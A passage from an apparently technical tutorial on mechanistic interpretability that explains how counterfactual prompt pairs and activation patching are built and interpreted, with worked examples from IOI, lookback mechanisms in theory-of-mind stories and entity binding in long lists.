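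Li and Janson prefer their constant partly because matched prompts take ingenuity to write and may not exist for broader behaviours. An edited prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the copied activation can still contain useful information. These are good reasons when measuring how much the network needs a component, but weaker ones when testing a causal model, because the researcher then wants to insert false information (spoofing). Copying the sum 9 into the run on 1+2+3 did this, and the output of 12 showed that it had worked. A single constant chosen to do as little harm as possible can't test whether the output follows the value of a variable.

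Current tools mostly use counterfactual prompts and include the alternatives for comparison. *MIB* evaluates every method with activations from counterfactual inputs, and tries mean and optimal ablation only for finding circuits. Circuits found with counterfactual prompts scored best, though the evaluation also used counterfactual prompts.

### Rules for matched pairs

A swap copies an activation from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. If a name takes four tokens in the original and three in the counterfactual, every later word sits one position earlier in the counterfactual, and a swap at token seven would replace one word's activation with a different word's. Researchers therefore match token counts. Zhang and Nanda used only single-token names for IOI, and in their arithmetic experiments they used only numbers up to 250 so that each would be a single token. The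 results therefore come from short, common names and small numbers.

Some researchers define a site by its role in the sentence rather than its position. *MIB* allows a site such as "the token of the correct answer choice", wherever that token falls in the prompt. The researcher then has to decide which tokens play the same role, and that decision is itself a small hypothesis.

Templates make matching easier because a sentence with a slot, such as "The ___ is in", keeps the grammar fixed while the contents of the slot vary. But templates can also make an experiment too narrow, since a network may handle one fixed phrase in a special way. For this reason, *MIB* uses six phrasings for each arithmetic problem.

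Many studies also discard items that the network gets wrong. In its tests of causal variables, *MIB* keeps a pair only if the model answers the original and every counterfactual correctly. A causal model that always gives the right answer can't explain a wrong one, so mistakes would lower the score without showing where the hypothesis fails. But this filter can remove many pairs. Gemma-2 2B answers 65% of *MIB*'s addition problems correctly, so if its mistakes on the two inputs were independent, only 42% of pairs would remain, compared with 92% for Llama-3.1 8B, which answers 96% correctly. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. A model that often gets carrying wrong would lose more of the problems that involve a carry, which researchers need to test whether it represents the carry at all. Any conclusion then applies only to problems the model can solve, and a comparison between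 two models may use different problems for each.

The IOI task shows why *MIB* specifies which counterfactual is paired with each input. Replacing a name with a random one tests how the network ranks the right name above an unrelated one, while swapping the two names in the sentence tests how it selects between those two. If two research groups chose their own counterfactuals, they could report different scores for the same component without their findings conflicting.

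### Automatic construction

Writing pairs of original and counterfactual prompts by hand is slow, which has kept much of the work on a few well-known tasks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that turns ordinary datasets into pairs. The user writes a template for each kind of prompt, and the software fills the templates from the columns of a spreadsheet or dataset. By default, it drops any pair whose prompts differ in token count, but it can also pad the shorter prompt with neutral tokens.

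If the dataset has no natural counterfactuals, CircuitKIT can generate them. It can replace a named entity with another of the same type, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, or reverse who did what to whom. These edits are meant to change the answer, while others, such as paraphrasing or adding an irrelevant sentence, are meant to preserve it.

Seth and colleagues warn against using edits that preserve the answer to discover a circuit. The reason is clearest in the usual measure of a component's effect, the difference between the logits of the two answers. If y is the right answer to the original and y′ the right answer to the counterfactual, the measure is

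$$m = \text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y')$$

When the edit preserves the answer, y and y′ are the same token, so m is zero whatever the researcher patches, and every component appears to have no effect. CircuitKIT therefore warns the user about such pairs or rejects them. These pairs are still useful for checking a circuit after discovery, because a paraphrase shouldn't change whether the circuit explains the behaviour.

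The warning doesn't apply to every test of a causal model. In the hierarchical equality task, the inputs (1, 1, 2, 3) and (5, 8, 7, 7) have the same answer, but the pair still helped to distinguish E from the alternatives. Such a test depends on whether the *patched* causal model gives a different output. A tool that compares only the unpatched answers would discard the pair.

Before running discovery, CircuitKIT also grades the dataset green, yellow or red. Its checks include whether token counts match, whether each answer is a single token, whether the model answers correctly often enough, and whether the two prompts produce different enough logits. These checks catch broken pairs, but they don't involve a causal model, so a dataset could pass them all and still fail to separate two hypotheses about what a site holds.

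### Differences between unmatched sources

Some studies compare two whole collections of prompts instead of matched pairs. In earlier work on why models refuse requests, researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions from one dataset and harmless instructions from another, then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

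Subtracting the mean activation on one collection of prompts from the mean on the other gives a vector r, which was treated as the direction that represents refusal. But r retains every systematic difference between the collections. If one consists mostly of short commands and the other of longer questions, r also includes directions for length and phrasing. A larger sample doesn't help, because averaging removes only accidental differences.

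To avoid this, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, had a language model cut out the phrase in a query that should make a model decline to answer, then replaced it with a phrase that should not. "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door" became "Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan". For questions beyond a model's knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. For ambiguous questions, they deleted a detail, so that "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" became "the film *Casino Royale*". They then checked that each pair was as intended.

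Deleting a detail changes the prompt's ambiguity and little else. Replacing lock-picking with meal planning keeps the request format but changes the topic as well as the harmfulness. Many of these topic differences should average out if the topics are varied, but if the harmful phrases all concern crime and the harmless ones all concern household tasks, the direction will still include topic. Itai and colleagues didn't need equal token counts because they recorded activations only at the final token.

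### Real values in unnatural combinations

Copying activations from a second run never forces a component to take an artificial value. This is a common argument for the method, and *MIB* gives it as a reason for using counterfactual inputs. However, the copied values are combined with activations from the original run, and there may be no input that produces that combination.

With the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Tokyo Tower, copying "Tokyo" over "Eiffel" before the first layer amounts to running the Tokyo prompt, so the activations stay natural. A few layers later, attention heads have already carried information from "Eiffel" to the residual stream at "Tower". Copying only the stream at "Tokyo" over the stream at "Eiffel" then leaves one position with information about a tower in Japan and the next with information about one in France.

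The same problem can arise inside a single vector when a researcher swaps only part of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple picture. Suppose that all natural activations lie inside a circle of radius r in two dimensions. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, the result is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

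$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is outside the circle. Both numbers are real values from natural activations, but the combination is not natural. Grant and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with nearly any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates, where every combination is allowed.

They also measured the effect for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three produced activations that were further from natural activations than samples of natural activations are from one another. They did not measure swaps of whole activation vectors, and they note that distance alone doesn't invalidate a method's conclusions.

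An unnatural patched activation is harmless if the following layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual, because they then calculate the same result as they would without the deviation. In other cases, the patch can activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues constructed a small example with four inputs and three hidden units, where a positive total means "class A". Natural class A inputs activate only the first or the second unit, never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes its output to A, but entirely through the third unit, so the experiment doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

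That example adds an average difference, but copying a real value in the same network can have a similar result. The network's two natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Copying the first number of the first activation into the second gives (1, 1, 1, 0). With the paper's weights, the third unit then has the value 1, although it is inactive for both original activations. The output is still A, so someone who checks only the output would miss this change.

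Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that an unnatural activation can leave the answer unchanged in one context and change it in another, so testing a patch on a single kind of prompt could miss the effect. They suggest reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

They also tried to reduce the problem during the search for a variable's location, by adding a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the causal variables. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without reducing IIA. In an artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with or without it.

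This remedy needs natural examples with the right combination of values, and they don't always exist. For the three-number sum, a patched state with S1 = 9 and W = 3 has a natural counterpart in 4+5+3. In the two-digit addition example, the patch removes the carry from 17+25. No natural problem has 7 and 5 in the ones column and no carry, so there is no natural activation to pull the patched one towards. Swaps that separate a variable from everything that normally accompanies it are the most revealing, but they are also the most likely to create states with no natural counterpart.

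*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty shrinks all deviations without targeting the harmful ones, a limitation that Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It proposes test cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so that researchers can score methods for detecting them. It also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that distorting interaction effects grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, which is another reason to prefer small edits.

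*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that tries to detect unnatural patched activations automatically. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, adjusting for the usual spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs. Both steps are questionable. The average *squared* distance for natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so a typical distance in 768 dimensions is about 28. A cutoff of 2 would therefore flag nearly everything unless the software rescales the distance. The size of the effect also can't separate a valid result from a spurious one, because successful patches are supposed to have large effects.

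*reward-lens* also describes Grant and colleagues as showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious. Their harmful cases were artificial examples, which show that the problem can occur. How often it misleads researchers in real language models remains unknown.

### Side effects beyond the measured answer

Most patching experiments record only one answer, so they can miss changes to everything else the model would have written. Comparing longer texts is difficult because language models choose tokens partly at random, and two runs may differ by chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, hold the randomness fixed. They describe the choice of each token as

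$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\text{logit}_t(w) + U_t(w)\,\big]$$

where U is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, added separately for each possible token. Choosing tokens this way gives exactly the model's usual probabilities. For a given sentence, they infer noise values that could have produced it, and then run a modified version of the model with the same noise. Any difference in the text then comes from the modification. Other accounts of the randomness could give the same probabilities and different counterfactual sentences, so the result depends partly on this choice.

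One study tested changes to a model's weights and activations that were supposed to be narrow. One method, MEMIT, edited GPT-2 XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. The researchers then compared the original and edited models on 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. MEMIT had the smallest side effects of the methods tested, but the edited model's text still differed from the original's by about 10–15%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. On sentences about the Louvre, more than the city changed. In one, the museum's founding changed from "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" to 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

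These percentages overstate the initial disturbance, because one changed token alters the context for all the tokens after it. They also come from knowledge editing, steering and further training, so they don't measure the side effects of an activation swap. But Ravfogel and colleagues found these side effects only by looking at whole sentences, including ones on topics the edit shouldn't have affected. In a patching experiment that checked only whether "Paris" had become "Rome", the edit to the Louvre sentence would have counted as a success.

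## Telling a pointer from the value it retrieves

When a patch changes "Paris" to "Rome", the copied activation must carry information about the landmark, but the change doesn't reveal in what form. A network can pass a word along by copying the word itself. It can also store a *pointer*, a reference to an earlier token where the network can find the word. Programmers know the same distinction: after x = 1 and y = x, y may hold its own copy of the 1 or only the location of x. Both arrangements give the right answer on ordinary inputs. CS 221M separates them with two prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names:

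- original: "Alice and Bob went to the library. Bob gave a book to"
- counterfactual: "Bob and Alice went to the library. Bob gave a book to"

The right completion is "Alice" in both cases. If a site holds the giver's name, copying it from the counterfactual run into the original changes nothing, because the name is "Bob" in both runs, and the output stays "Alice". Now suppose the site points to the giver's first mention. Bob is the second name in the original but the first in the counterfactual, so the copied pointer refers to the first name. That name is Alice in the original, so the network treats Alice as the giver and completes the sentence with "Bob".

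Both prompts have the answer "Alice", not "Bob", so patching either an idle site or a site holding the finished answer would leave the output at "Alice". This pair therefore rules out three rival explanations at once, which no single pair could do in the hierarchical equality task. CircuitKIT's automatic check would have warned against this pair or rejected it, because the two unpatched answers are the same.

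This counterfactual does not rule out that a site points to the recipient, the name to pick, instead of the giver, the name to avoid. Alice is the first name in the original and the second in the counterfactual, so copying a pointer to the recipient also gives "Bob". The answer is the same either way because, with only two names, avoiding one means picking the other.

### Both a pointer and a name

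Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They patched the combined output of the four S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Without a patch, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.55 on average. When they copied in the heads' output from prompts with the first two names swapped, the average difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model now favored the repeated name. If the patch had only destroyed information, the difference should have been near 0.

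But if the heads had carried only a pointer, the average should have fallen to about −3.55, a full reversal. To find out why it didn't fall that far, Wang and colleagues varied the position and the name separately. In their counterfactuals, the repeated name was the same as in the original, a random name, or the other name in the sentence, and its first mention was either in the same position as in the original or in the other one.

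| Repeated name in the counterfactual | Same position | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both changes matter, and their effects roughly add up. Let p be 1 if the position is the same and −1 if it is the other one. Let t be 1 for the same name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

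with an average error of 7% of the unpatched value. So the heads carry a pointer and a copy of the name, and the pointer has more than twice the weight. A researcher who recorded only which name came out on top would have counted the swap as a success for the pointer hypothesis and missed the copied name.

The output of the heads that supply this signal is closer to a pure pointer. Copying it from prompts with the position changed produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while copying it from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8%.

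Another counterfactual narrowed down what the pointer records. Wang and colleagues put a longer opening before the sentence, which moved every name further from the start but kept the distance between the two mentions of the giver the same. Copying the S-inhibition heads' output from these prompts barely changed the score, which was 3.57 compared with 3.56 before. The pointer therefore doesn't record the absolute position of the first mention, and more likely records how far back the first mention is from the second.

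### How a network could follow a pointer

A pointer is useful only if some later step fetches what it refers to. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, propose a general mechanism for this, which they call a *lookback*. It has four steps:

1. A source token supplies a reference, such as "second character in the story".
2. Attention heads copy the reference to a later token that holds useful information. The copy there is the *address*, and the useful information next to it is the *payload*.
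3. Attention heads also copy the reference to a token further on, where the network will need the information. This copy is the pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address, and an attention head moves the payload to the token with the pointer.

The matching in step 4 uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. Let r with subscript s be the residual stream at an earlier token, and r with subscript t the stream at a later one. The attention that a head at t gives to s is proportional to

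$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training and d is the length of the resulting vectors. The pointer is part of the later stream and the address is part of the earlier one. They needn't be identical, as long as the product is large after the matrices have transformed them. Other matrices determine what the head then copies.

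Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this arrangement. A language model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it can't prepare in advance just the fact needed for the answer. If it stores a label next to each fact, it can build the matching pointer once it processes the question.

### Stories with interchangeable parts

The study concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe. In a classic test, Sally holds an outdated belief because she lacks information that Anne has. Language models can answer some such questions, but their answers alone don't show whether they use a systematic method or superficial associations.

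Prakash and colleagues couldn't use most existing tests because models fail many of them, and a swap reveals little about an algorithm that doesn't work. The tests also lack counterfactual stories. One dataset, BigToM, avoided both problems but didn't allow every change they needed. In one of its stories, someone opens a gate, which releases water and causes a flood. If a researcher changes the story so that the gate stays closed, the rest still describes a flood and no longer makes sense.

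They therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of template stories whose parts can vary independently. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Each story has two characters, two objects and two *states* (here, the drinks), drawn from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. Some stories specify whether each character can observe the other. The prompt also includes the rules that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the right answer is otherwise "unknown".

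The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and answers about 95% of the basic questions correctly and 92% of those with a statement about who can observe whom. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, and repeated the swap at every layer.

The first step was a coarse search for the route each piece of information takes through the model. In the original input, the question was about Bob but the story was about David and Carla, so the answer was "unknown". In the counterfactual, the story included Bob. Copying the residual stream at his name from the counterfactual run into the original run changed the output to "beer". Similar swaps traced the objects and drinks. Information about the character and object reached the final token first, and the drink replaced it in later layers. One would expect this order if the final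 token first receives a reference and then the word it refers to.

### The hypothesized algorithm

The causal model starts by giving every character, object and state an *ordering ID*, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second. It doesn't depend on the word, so any other character in Bob's place would get the same ID.

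This part of the hypothesis came from earlier work. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt were probably the first to suggest that models tag related words with a shared ID. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui then found a small part of the activations that encodes order. Prakash and colleagues recount on their project page that editing this part could change which attribute a model associated with an entity.

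The model answers a question with two lookbacks. For the *binding lookback*, the token for each drink stores the IDs of its character and object as the address and the drink's own ID as the payload:

| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| "beer" | first character, first object | first state |
| "coffee" | second character, second object | second state |

For a question about Carla and the cup, the pointer is "second character, second object". It matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second state". In the *answer lookback*, "second state" becomes the pointer and retrieves the word "coffee". For a question about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither address, so the answer is "unknown".

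### Coffee, beer and tea

Prakash and colleagues tested the last step first. The original is the story above, with coffee as the answer. In the counterfactual, Carla and her cup come first, Bob and his bottle come second, and both drinks are new. Carla's cup now contains tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The site is the residual stream at the final token, the colon after "Answer". The possible contents of that site predict three different outputs:

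| What the final token holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the output uses | coffee |
| The names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The ordering ID of the right drink | beer |
| The right drink itself | tea |

In the counterfactual, the correct drink is the first one. If the site holds an ID for that position, the original run retrieves its own first drink, which is beer.

When Prakash and colleagues made the swap anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the output changed to "beer". When they made it after layer 56, the output changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs. The final token therefore holds a pointer in the middle layers and the word itself in the late layers, and the model retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56.

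"Beer" is much stronger evidence than "tea". On almost any account of the network, copying a late enough activation will bring over the counterfactual's answer, "tea". But "beer" doesn't occur in the counterfactual story, so the copied activation can't have supplied it. It also isn't the answer the original run would have given without the swap. The original run supplied the word and the copied activation determined which word was chosen, as we would expect if the activation held a pointer. An output that matches neither input's answer is useful for this reason, as the 12 was in the three-number sum.

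Damage to the network doesn't explain why the output is consistently "beer" across nearly twenty layers and then becomes "tea", although a damaged network might also switch to the only other drink in the story. Prakash and colleagues also repeated the experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with three characters, three objects and three drinks. A network that merely avoided the original answer would have two drinks to choose from, but the results again fitted the two lookbacks.

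The pair leaves open whether the result at layers 34 to 52 comes from a single lookback that goes straight from the character and object to the drink. In the example, the first character always uses the first object and the first drink, so if the final token still held the IDs of the character and object, the swap would give it "first character, first object", which would also lead to "beer". Ruling this out with the same kind of swap would require stories in which the drinks appear in a different order from the characters and objects.

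The original and counterfactual stories can have little in common, as a test on BigToM shows. The original's answer was "almond milk", the second of two states in its story. The counterfactual came from an unrelated story, and its answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two states. Copying the final token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run between layers 33 and 51 changed the output to "oat milk", the first state in the original story. Copying it after layer 59 changed the output to "thrilling plot".

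These stories weren't matched word for word and only needed to have their answers in different positions, as about half of all random pairs of answerable two-state questions would. On random pairs with different answers, a site holding the ID would score 100%, an idle site about 50% and a site holding the word 0%. This step therefore required the hypothesis about order but not careful construction of each pair.

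### Swapping what the drinks are labelled with

To find the addresses and payloads, Prakash and colleagues kept every word and changed only the order of the two events. In the counterfactual, Carla fills the cup with coffee and then Bob fills the bottle with beer. The answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee" in both stories.

The intervention targets the two drink tokens. It replaces the activation at "beer" with the one at "beer" from the counterfactual, and does the same for "coffee". Each word stays where it was, so if the tokens hold only the words, the output should not change. If the tokens also hold ordering IDs, the intervention swaps those IDs. "Beer" then has the IDs for "second character, second object", which the question's pointer refers to, so the output becomes "beer".

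As with Alice and Bob, the two stories have the same answer, but the patched run gives a different one. This happened most reliably between layers 33 and 38. In earlier layers, the swap only replaced a word with itself.

The timing gives some support to two separate lookbacks, because the network seems to use these labels well before the drink reaches the final token. But the algorithm doesn't explain why the effect weakens after layer 38. The drink tokens should also hold the address for the answer lookback, which happens only after layer 52, so swapping them at layer 45, for example, should still redirect the retrieval to "beer".

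### Why one token has to stay frozen

Prakash and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the ordering IDs at the drink tokens come from the characters and objects. They used a counterfactual that reversed the order of the characters and objects and replaced the drinks. They copied the activations at the characters and objects into the original story, again between identical words. Carla's token then carried "first" instead of "second", and Bob's carried "second" instead of "first".

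By itself, this swap should have no effect even if the hypothesis is right. The new ID at Carla's token goes to both the address at "coffee" and the pointer in the question, so both change from "second" to "first" and still match.

To make the hypothesis testable, the researchers changed the pointer while keeping the address as it was. They did this by *freezing* the drink tokens. Wang and colleagues use this term for a special kind of patch, which resets an activation to its value in a run on the same input without the earlier edits. The table follows the IDs through each run:

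| Run | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Pointer for Carla's cup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | first | second | second | coffee |
| Characters and objects swapped | second | first | first | coffee |
| Same swap, drink tokens frozen | first | second | first | beer |

Swaps at layers 20 to 34 changed the output to "beer" when the drink tokens were frozen, but didn't reliably change it otherwise. The result without freezing would mean little alone, because a site with no effect would also leave the output at "coffee". Together, the results show that the site affects the answer but that its effect normally cancels out.

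Choosing the two inputs well isn't always enough, because the same pair and the same site gave a positive or a negative result depending on what the researchers held fixed. Someone who patched one site at a time would have found that swapping these tokens changes nothing, and might have concluded that the tokens carry no ordering information.

Freezing also raises the concern about unnatural mixtures of activations. In the frozen run, Carla is marked as first at her own token but as second in the label next to her drink, and no ordinary story would produce that combination. However, the output did change to the specific drink that the causal model predicted.

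Prakash and colleagues also separated the pointer into its two parts, using questions whose answer was "unknown". For Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object". Changing the character part to "second" makes the pointer match the address at "coffee", while changing the object part to "first" makes it match the address at "beer". Using these swaps, they located the parts at the character and the object named in the question. Both parts then reach the final token by layer 34.

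### Two patches that fail separately

The hypothesis includes a third lookback for the stories about observation. If the text says "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the right answer to a question about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, the network creates a *visibility ID* at that sentence, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to the question as a pointer.

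In the original story, the character in the question couldn't observe the other character's action, so the answer was "unknown". The counterfactual was a different story in which the character could. The researchers looked for layers where a swap changed "unknown" to the drink the character would have observed.

| Tokens swapped | Layers where the output changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10–23 |
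| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap works alone, but the two work together. The lookback hypothesis explains this result. By layer 24, the network has already made the pointer and the address. Swapping only the sentences replaces just the address, and swapping only the question replaces just the pointer. Either way, the pointer and address no longer match and the network retrieves nothing, but swapping both restores the match.

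Patching one site at a time would have suggested that the information vanished at layer 24 and came back at layer 32, so the joint patch is useful. But it's weaker evidence for a pointer than the change from coffee to beer. Replacing both groups of tokens should work under many hypotheses, because information traveling from one to the other has to be in at least one of them. Ordinary copying could also produce the gap if it were spread over several layers. Patching only the sentences would then miss information that had already been copied out, and patching only the question wouldn't stop the rest from arriving later.

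More direct evidence would come from the attention heads, where the pointer and address are supposed to match. For the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues found that the weight matrices that form attention queries in later layers read strongly from the part of the activation that holds the pointer. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is correlational. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on the lookback account and identifies a component that selects between a character's belief and reality. That component may be close to the lookback's pointer, but the paper leaves open whether the two match until someone tests the attention queries and keys directly.

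### How far the results extend

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same pattern. Of the 15 models they had tested on the stories, only these two and Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered more than 80% correctly both with and without statements about who could observe whom. The result therefore concerns models that can do the task, and the other 12 may handle the stories differently.

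The evidence from BigToM is more limited, because its stories allowed only some of the experiments. Besides the oat milk result, a visibility patch at the sentence worked up to layer 17, a patch at the question worked after layer 26, and patching both worked at every layer. These layer ranges are similar to those for CausalToM. But when the researchers used a learned mask to find which part of the activation holds a pointer, the results for the two datasets differed significantly. The algorithm may be the same, but someone who finds the pointer in one kind of story can't assume it is in the same place in another.

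Eighty pairs are enough to establish an effect this consistent within a template. If a swap failed on 4% of such stories, the chance of no failures in 80 independent pairs would be about 4%. More pairs from the same template wouldn't show what happens in a novel with ten characters who come and go. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports from later work that even in long lists, order alone becomes an unreliable guide in the middle.

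In the stories without observation, a character either filled the container or has no belief about it, so Carla's belief about the cup is always true. A model can therefore answer by matching characters, objects and drinks, without representing that a belief might be false. These experiments are good evidence about how models connect the parts of a story, but weaker evidence about theory of mind than the study's title suggests. BigToM includes false beliefs, but the tests on it were less complete.

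The two-character design also doesn't identify the payload of the visibility lookback. Prakash and colleagues suspect it is the observed character's ordering ID. When they blocked attention from the second sentence about observation to earlier sentences, the swap worked less well, so some information seems to move from those sentences to that one. But Carla is the only character Bob could observe, so a payload of "second character", "Carla", "the other character" or just "this character can see" would lead to the same drink.

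A third character would separate these possibilities, because Bob could then observe Carla but not Dave. The researchers tried stories with three characters. All three models could answer the basic questions, but none could consistently answer the questions about who had observed what, so the researchers did not have reliable correct answers to build the pairs from.

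## One pair that separates three rival mechanisms

Ordering IDs are enough for a story with two or three characters. A question about the eleventh of twenty people is harder because the model has to distinguish "eleventh" from "tenth" and "twelfth", and looking the person up by name might work better. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested which method language models use as lists get longer. They stated three hypotheses and built a pair of inputs on which each one predicts a different word. This is probably the fullest published example of designing counterfactuals to separate specific rival hypotheses, partly because they also found and fixed a flaw in their own design.

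The inputs are lists of short facts followed by a question, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Each fact contains an *entity group*, here a person and a food. *Binding* means linking the members of a group so that the model can later use one to find another.

### Three causal models for one question

Each hypothesis is a causal model with one intermediate variable, which the network would hold at the final token just before retrieving the answer.

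| Mechanism | What the variable holds | Value when the question is about Tim | How the model gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the right group in the list | 4 | Take the food in that group |
| Lexical | The name in the question | Tim | Find the group with that name and take its food |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word | pointer to "tea" | Follow the pointer, if the word is in the list |

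All three mechanisms return "tea". The positional mechanism corresponds to the ordering ID in the lookback studies. Most people would guess that the model uses the lexical mechanism.

The reflexive mechanism makes more sense for the question "Who loves tea?" than for a question whose answer is "tea", where a model that can point to "tea" seems to have found the answer already. Attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the token "Tim" can't receive information about the tea mentioned after it. A search for a name labelled "tea" would therefore find nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" to this one, then to the final token, where it follows the pointer back to "Tim".

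### Building the pair

The counterfactual uses the same eight words in a different arrangement and asks about someone else:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The site is the residual stream at the final token. In the counterfactual run, the positional variable is 2, the lexical variable is "Ann", and the reflexive variable points to "pie". After the swap, the original run has to use one of these values on its own list:

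- Position 2 in the original belongs to Joe, so the positional mechanism gives "jam".
- Ann's food in the original is ale, so the lexical mechanism gives "ale".
- "Pie" occurs in the original, so the reflexive mechanism gives "pie".
- If the swap has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

Each difference between the two lists separates two predictions. Moving Ann from group 1 to group 2 separates the prediction based on her position from the one based on her name. Giving her pie instead of ale separates the name-based prediction from the food-based one. Because pie is in group 3 of the original list, the food-based prediction also differs from the position-based one. The original question is about Tim because none of the three copied values leads to his group.

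CS 221M teaches a shorter version with three groups, in which both questions are about Ann. The lexical prediction and the original answer are then both "ale", so an "ale" after the swap could mean either that the model looked up Ann or that the swap did nothing. Three groups cannot fix this, because distinguishing four outcomes requires four different foods in the original list. The hierarchical equality task had the same problem more severely, because it has only two possible outputs.

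### Why short lists pointed to position alone

A list of two groups has no middle group, and a list of three has only one. Earlier studies that described models well with position alone used lists this short. Two other studies used seven groups and also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

The change from "coffee" to "beer" in the story experiment shows that position dominated there. But a reflexive pointer would have pointed to "tea", the counterfactual's answer, which isn't in the original story. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position when a pointer has no target, so a model that used both mechanisms would probably have looked purely positional on that pair. In the earlier studies with two or three groups, the questions were also only about the last member of each group, where the reflexive mechanism turned out to matter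 least.

Lists of two also leave a disturbed model only one other answer to switch to, as with the two drinks in the story. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still relies on such lists. Its test subtracts the average activation for questions about one pair, adds the average for questions about the other, and counts how often the answer flips. Averaging over many words should remove anything specific to one name, but a flip could still come from disturbing the model. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* uses lists of four for this reason when it tests whether such an average can select a chosen fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average selected the chosen fact in 84.1% of cases, while random vectors of the same length almost never did.

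### What twenty groups showed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the four-group design to lists of 20 groups. The three mechanisms always picked out different groups, which could be anywhere in the list. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the final token carries binding information at layers 16 to 18. They patched layer 18, the last one before the model retrieves the answer.

When the copied position was at either end of the list, the model followed it almost exclusively. In the middle of the list, position explained about 20% of the answers. This is more than the 5% expected from a random pick among 20 groups, but far less than we would expect if the model relied on position alone.

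Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the copied position. The positional signal therefore seems to be blurred in the middle, not absent. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* offers an explanation for the blur. It treats each place in the list as an address in activation space and finds that later addresses lie closer together. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the model's state, and the nearest other address is a distance d away, the chance of ending up on the wrong side of the midpoint is

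$$\Pr(\text{noise towards the neighbour} > d/2) = \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

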